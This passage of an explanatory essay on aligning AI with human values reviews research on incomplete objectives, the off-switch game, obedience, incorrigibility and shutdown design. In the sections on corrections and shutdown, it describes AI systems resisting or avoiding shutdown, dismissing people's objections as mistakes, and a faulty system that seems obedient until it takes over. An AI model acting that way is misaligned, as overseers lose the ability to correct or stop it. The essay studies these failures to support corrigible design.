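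OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. All the participants could read English, so the survey missed many people the models affect. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

### Keeping disagreements visible

That later work includes *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of the criteria people use to judge answers. It draws on the same survey, in which participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Removing unusable entries left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The published dataset includes this full list and a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

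The short list of criteria is easier to use than the full list, but it can hide a dispute. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria in the full list would limit the answer to those advantages, while others require it to discuss the effects on gender equality. The short list keeps the requirement to discuss gender equality and drops the limit. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

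In the full list, each criterion counts in proportion to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it counts for 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant adds and nobody else rates also counts for 10 if that participant rates it 10. This protects unusual concerns, but it also gives participants an incentive to exaggerate their ratings.

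To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 75% when the researchers compared the scores with the participants' average ranking for each prompt. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, so a group model can predict the average well and still predict any one member's preferences poorly.

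Hitzig and colleagues conclude that when people are split over a prompt, a model may have no single stable target to match. They suggest reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company was still investing in.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, has participants do more of the combining of their values. It collects their judgements about which values are wiser, as described in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, in a "moral graph". Participants can endorse a value they didn't start with, which averaging their existing priorities wouldn't reveal. However, the graph can't replace a model of what the group values now.

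## Acting on a model that may still be wrong

A municipality may have to choose an energy policy before anyone has finished testing its models of residents' values. The harm done by the remaining errors depends on how the models are used. If councillors read a report that leaves out fair distribution, they may remember residents' complaints about it and allow for it themselves. Software that searches thousands of plans for the highest score can't do that. It will choose a slightly cheaper but very unfair plan over a fair one that costs slightly more, and the more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find such an unfair plan. The robot that learned to feed patients had this problem, because its model predicted comparisons well but was a poor guide to action.

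### When an incomplete objective does unlimited damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as amounts of several things a person values. More of each is better, but they compete for limited resources. An AI system's objective includes only some of them, and the system keeps changing the world until it can't raise that objective any further.

Suppose a resident values savings (x) and the landscape (y), and her true utility, which counts everything she values, is

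U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Each extra point of savings (x) or landscape (y) adds half as much as the one before. Resources limit x + y to 4, and either value can fall below zero, which is just a reference level. The system's objective is x alone, so it keeps trading landscape for savings.

| Savings (the system's objective) | Landscape | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
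| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The first two points of savings help her. The next two cancel the gain, and after that she loses more with each additional point while the system's score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete objective eventually drives true utility below any level, however low, under two conditions:

- The states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
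- At least one value that the objective leaves out can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

If the first condition fails, damage is no longer guaranteed. Compactness is hard to check directly, so the paper gives three simpler conditions that together ensure it. First, the benefit of one more unit of a value, relative to the resources it uses, must never increase and must shrink towards zero as the person gets more. Second, utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per value. Third, the resources needed for another unit must never fall below some positive minimum. The example meets all three conditions.

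Small changes to the example show why the conditions matter. If the landscape couldn't fall below 0, the system would stop in the third row, where the resident is no worse off than at the start. If her utility were x + y, it would be 4 in every row, because each point of savings would make up for a lost point of landscape.

The theorem covers the long run, so it doesn't show how soon the damage begins. In a simulated recommender system, the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the objective includes, total utility rises at first and eventually falls below its starting level, so early success is poor evidence that an objective is complete.

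### What regular updates change

In a second version of the model, the person reviews the state of the world at fixed intervals and either sets a new objective or switches the system off. These reviews aren't enough by themselves, because a system could ruin the landscape for a tiny saving before the first one. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unnamed value only when this frees resources for a named one. The person names the values that currently matter most to her per unit of resources. Each step then makes her better off if the system changes the world only slightly between reviews.

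At the start of the example, another point of savings matters 16 times as much as another point of landscape, so she names savings as the objective. If the system moves one point between reviews, she can stop it when savings and landscape are both at 2, the best possible outcome. If it moves six points, her utility is already −2.02 at the first review. How often someone must update an objective therefore depends on how fast the system acts.

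The result assumes that the person can tell which values matter most at each review. It isn't guaranteed to hold for an analyst who updates the weights on the same incomplete list of values. The system must also allow the update.

### How a wrong model dismisses a correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person switch it off. If the person never makes mistakes, proposing is never worse than the other two options, because she will stop the plan exactly when it is bad for her.

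The result changes if she can be wrong. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, proposing the plan is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

The robot should propose the plan only if the person's error rate, e, is below 30%, the probability the robot gives to the plan being bad. A robot that is 99% confident in its plan would bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. People in the kidney study changed their answers to repeated questions far more often than that, so a system that treated those changes as their error rate could ignore nearly everyone whenever it was highly confident.

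A system that is confident in its model of human values is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a system can be just as confident in a wrong model. Suppose a system whose list of values omits care proposes moving a nursing home's visiting budget to a gym. Amber objects, but no weighting of the values on the list can explain her objection, so the system concludes that she made a mistake. If it learned less from corrections its model can't explain, it would avoid learning the wrong lesson, but that wouldn't stop it from moving the visiting budget.

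### Missing and superfluous features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated this conflict. In each round, a person orders one of ten actions, sometimes the wrong one. The robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest, whether or not she ordered it.

If its model has the right features, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to disregard the person's mistakes. This advantage is largest when the person makes many mistakes. If features are missing, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model has unnecessary features, the robot obeys more often than it would with the right ones, but it still eventually does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward including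 too many features rather than too few.

Missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose, for example, that three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the robot's features, and the person orders the middle one. No weights make that action better than both of the others, so the robot will never take it. A third feature on which the middle action scores highest would make the order reasonable.

Their test for missing features uses this fact:

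1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each order, it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action.
3. If they nearly always do, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise, it keeps obeying.

The test works because the robot uses maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed order most probable. When there is only one order, those weights will reproduce it if any weights can. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

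An analyst can run a similar check on a resident's choices by asking whether any weights on the value list would make each chosen option the best. But in the simulation, the features varied independently, so no visible feature could stand in for a missing one. In Amber's first choices, mental health rose and fell with care, so one could stand in for the other and the choices would pass the check. Adding features also makes the check less sensitive, because the robot can then explain almost any order, which is partly why it becomes more obedient.

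### When the shutdown instruction doesn't work

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) looks at errors in the code that interprets what a person wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a type of assistance game, an AI tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from her what that reward is.

In Carey's example, a safe action earns 1 and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's mistake turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty system expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. For the same reason, it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These losses lower her average result by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset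 because she never gains more than 2.

Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the system to obey shutdown instructions | The person can earn 0.9 on average, if the system can't avoid the point where the instruction works |
| The same, when the system can avoid that point | The faulty system goes around it |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | The system shuts down even when it works properly, so it earns nothing |
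| Compensate the system for what it loses by shutting down | Works if going around costs a little, fails if it brings a small benefit |

Carey also describes a system that would pass the test Milli and colleagues propose. The system records a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it seems to predict the person perfectly while she repeatedly chooses the good one. It then takes over and always does the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the system will never shut down again.

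Carey doesn't estimate how often such errors occur, and a sign error is unusually simple. But the examples show that the off-switch game's guarantee depends on correct code for interpreting the person, and people most need an off switch when that code is wrong.

### Fully updated deference

An AI's uncertainty about what people want may also protect them only for a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI has a reason to defer only while it expects people to know something it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that has two equally likely theories of what people want. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want, which may serve its goal better than a guess. It could also resist being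 switched off, find out which theory is right and act on it, and it has a reason to do this if it expects to learn enough.

That would be harmless if one of the theories were right, but both could be wrong. Suppose a system is unsure how residents weigh cost against landscape. It could question them until it knew the exact weights without ever considering fairness. It would then have no further reason to defer, even though its objective still left out fairness.

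Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that an AI can become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers initially gave the true one a probability of zero, which they shouldn't do. He argues that if they exclude the true objective but include one that delivers 99.9% of the same benefit, people will still be far better off than through their own efforts. He also objects that "resist and keep observing" is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission for it unless the action is certain to be harmless.

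Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain or right. In his view, any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but that AI still wouldn't let them correct a mistake in the rule.

Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI's model could be wrong in a way that no evidence can correct. An inferred value model clearly could be if its list of values is fixed, because evidence can change only the weights. The theorem on incomplete objectives also limits Russell's second reply. An objective that names nine of ten values may not deliver nearly all the benefit, even if it looks nearly right.

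*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a different reason for optimism. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would see a difference between obeying a request and defying it, even if the consequences were the same. This would help even when the agent's other values were wrong, but only if it had learned to care about such requests.

### Staying uncertain and asking

Amber's early choices fixed the combined weight of care and mental health at 0.8 but not the split between them. Suppose a proposal adds two points of mental health and removes one of care, and the system assigns equal probability to two possible splits.

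| Weights (care, mental health) | Value of the proposal |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 0.55 |

A system that maximises the average will go ahead, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it cautious. If it can ask Amber first, it will drop the proposal in the first case and gain 1.3 in the second, for an average of 0.65. That is only 0.1 more than acting without asking, so the system will skip the question if asking reduces the value by more than 0.1.

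Repeated questions can become a burden. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug. The post also shows that in a game with many rounds, a robot may refuse to shut down so that it can try to propose something better. Adding a "wait" instruction fixes this, and robots that refuse tend to pause rather than carry out the plan the person rejected.

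Uncertainty is necessary in some settings for an AI to allow shutdown, but it is not sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI may disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each knows something the other doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee an assistance-game agent will respect shutdown requests, including that people never make such requests unnecessarily.

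### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system should treat the objective it receives as a clue to what its designer wants. The clue is reliable only for situations like those the designer had in mind:

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the training situations, judged by the true weights, and β is the designer's competence. Two candidates for the true weights remain equally plausible if they rate the training behaviour equally highly relative to the alternatives, even if they disagree about everything else.

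In one experiment, a designer writes an objective for a simulated robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot then encounters lava. Since there was no lava in training, any weight for lava fits the designer's objective equally well. The robot samples plausible weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case result across them, so it avoids the lava. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive through it.

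The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot was more likely to enter lava because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it had to infer the plausible weights from behaviour planned on already classified terrain. A value classifier can similarly hide something new by giving it a familiar label, so a system that must notice missing values needs the original justifications as well as their labels.

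Caution about unfamiliar options can rule out good ones too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In Amber's case, the worst-case rule rejects the proposal because it might be worth −0.2, even though its average benefit is 0.55. The method also requires a lot of computation, and it can't be expected to work unless the possible objectives include something close to the true one.

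*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces the lost benefit by asking the designer to choose between possible objectives. This method performed substantially better than the original inverse reward design in new test environments, but it takes more of the designer's time.

### Limiting how hard the system optimises

A designer can limit how much a system changes the world, slow it down, or forbid it to affect anything its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the last rule works in their model. If the omitted values stay constant and the objective is otherwise correct, any increase in the objective is a real improvement.

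But the rule also blocks useful trades. In the example of savings and landscape, all the resources are in use at the start, so a system that must leave the landscape alone can't save anything. The resident stays at 0.94 when she could have had 1.50. Values that nobody has listed are also hard to protect. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world, but this discourages good changes along with bad ones.

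A cap on speed or scale is easier to apply because it doesn't require a complete list. Its drawback is delay, which can be serious if the current situation is harmful.

### A route for correction outside the model

The remaining option is to let people stop the system regardless of what its model predicts about their reasons. Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which still works if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and ideally it would have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

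Others have suggested ways to remove the incentive to resist interruption or shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes agents that plan as if nobody will ever interrupt them, so they have no reason to prevent interruptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no expected benefit, however large, can outweigh them.

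A separate route for stopping the system gives up the benefit of letting it overrule people who are wrong. It also works only if someone notices the problem in time, and stopping the system doesn't show which part of the model needs repair. Milli and colleagues think AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience while the systems' models are unreliable. That is sensible advice for inferred value models, because many of their errors are hard to detect.

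A municipality could provide a separate route by giving residents the right to suspend an automated decision. If Amber objects to the cut in visiting hours, the visits continue until a person has reviewed her complaint, even if the system rates the complaint as probably mistaken. Some residents will delay decisions that would have been good for everyone, so the municipality needs enough staff to review objections quickly. It can reserve automatic suspension for decisions that are hard to reverse and review complaints about other decisions after they take effect.
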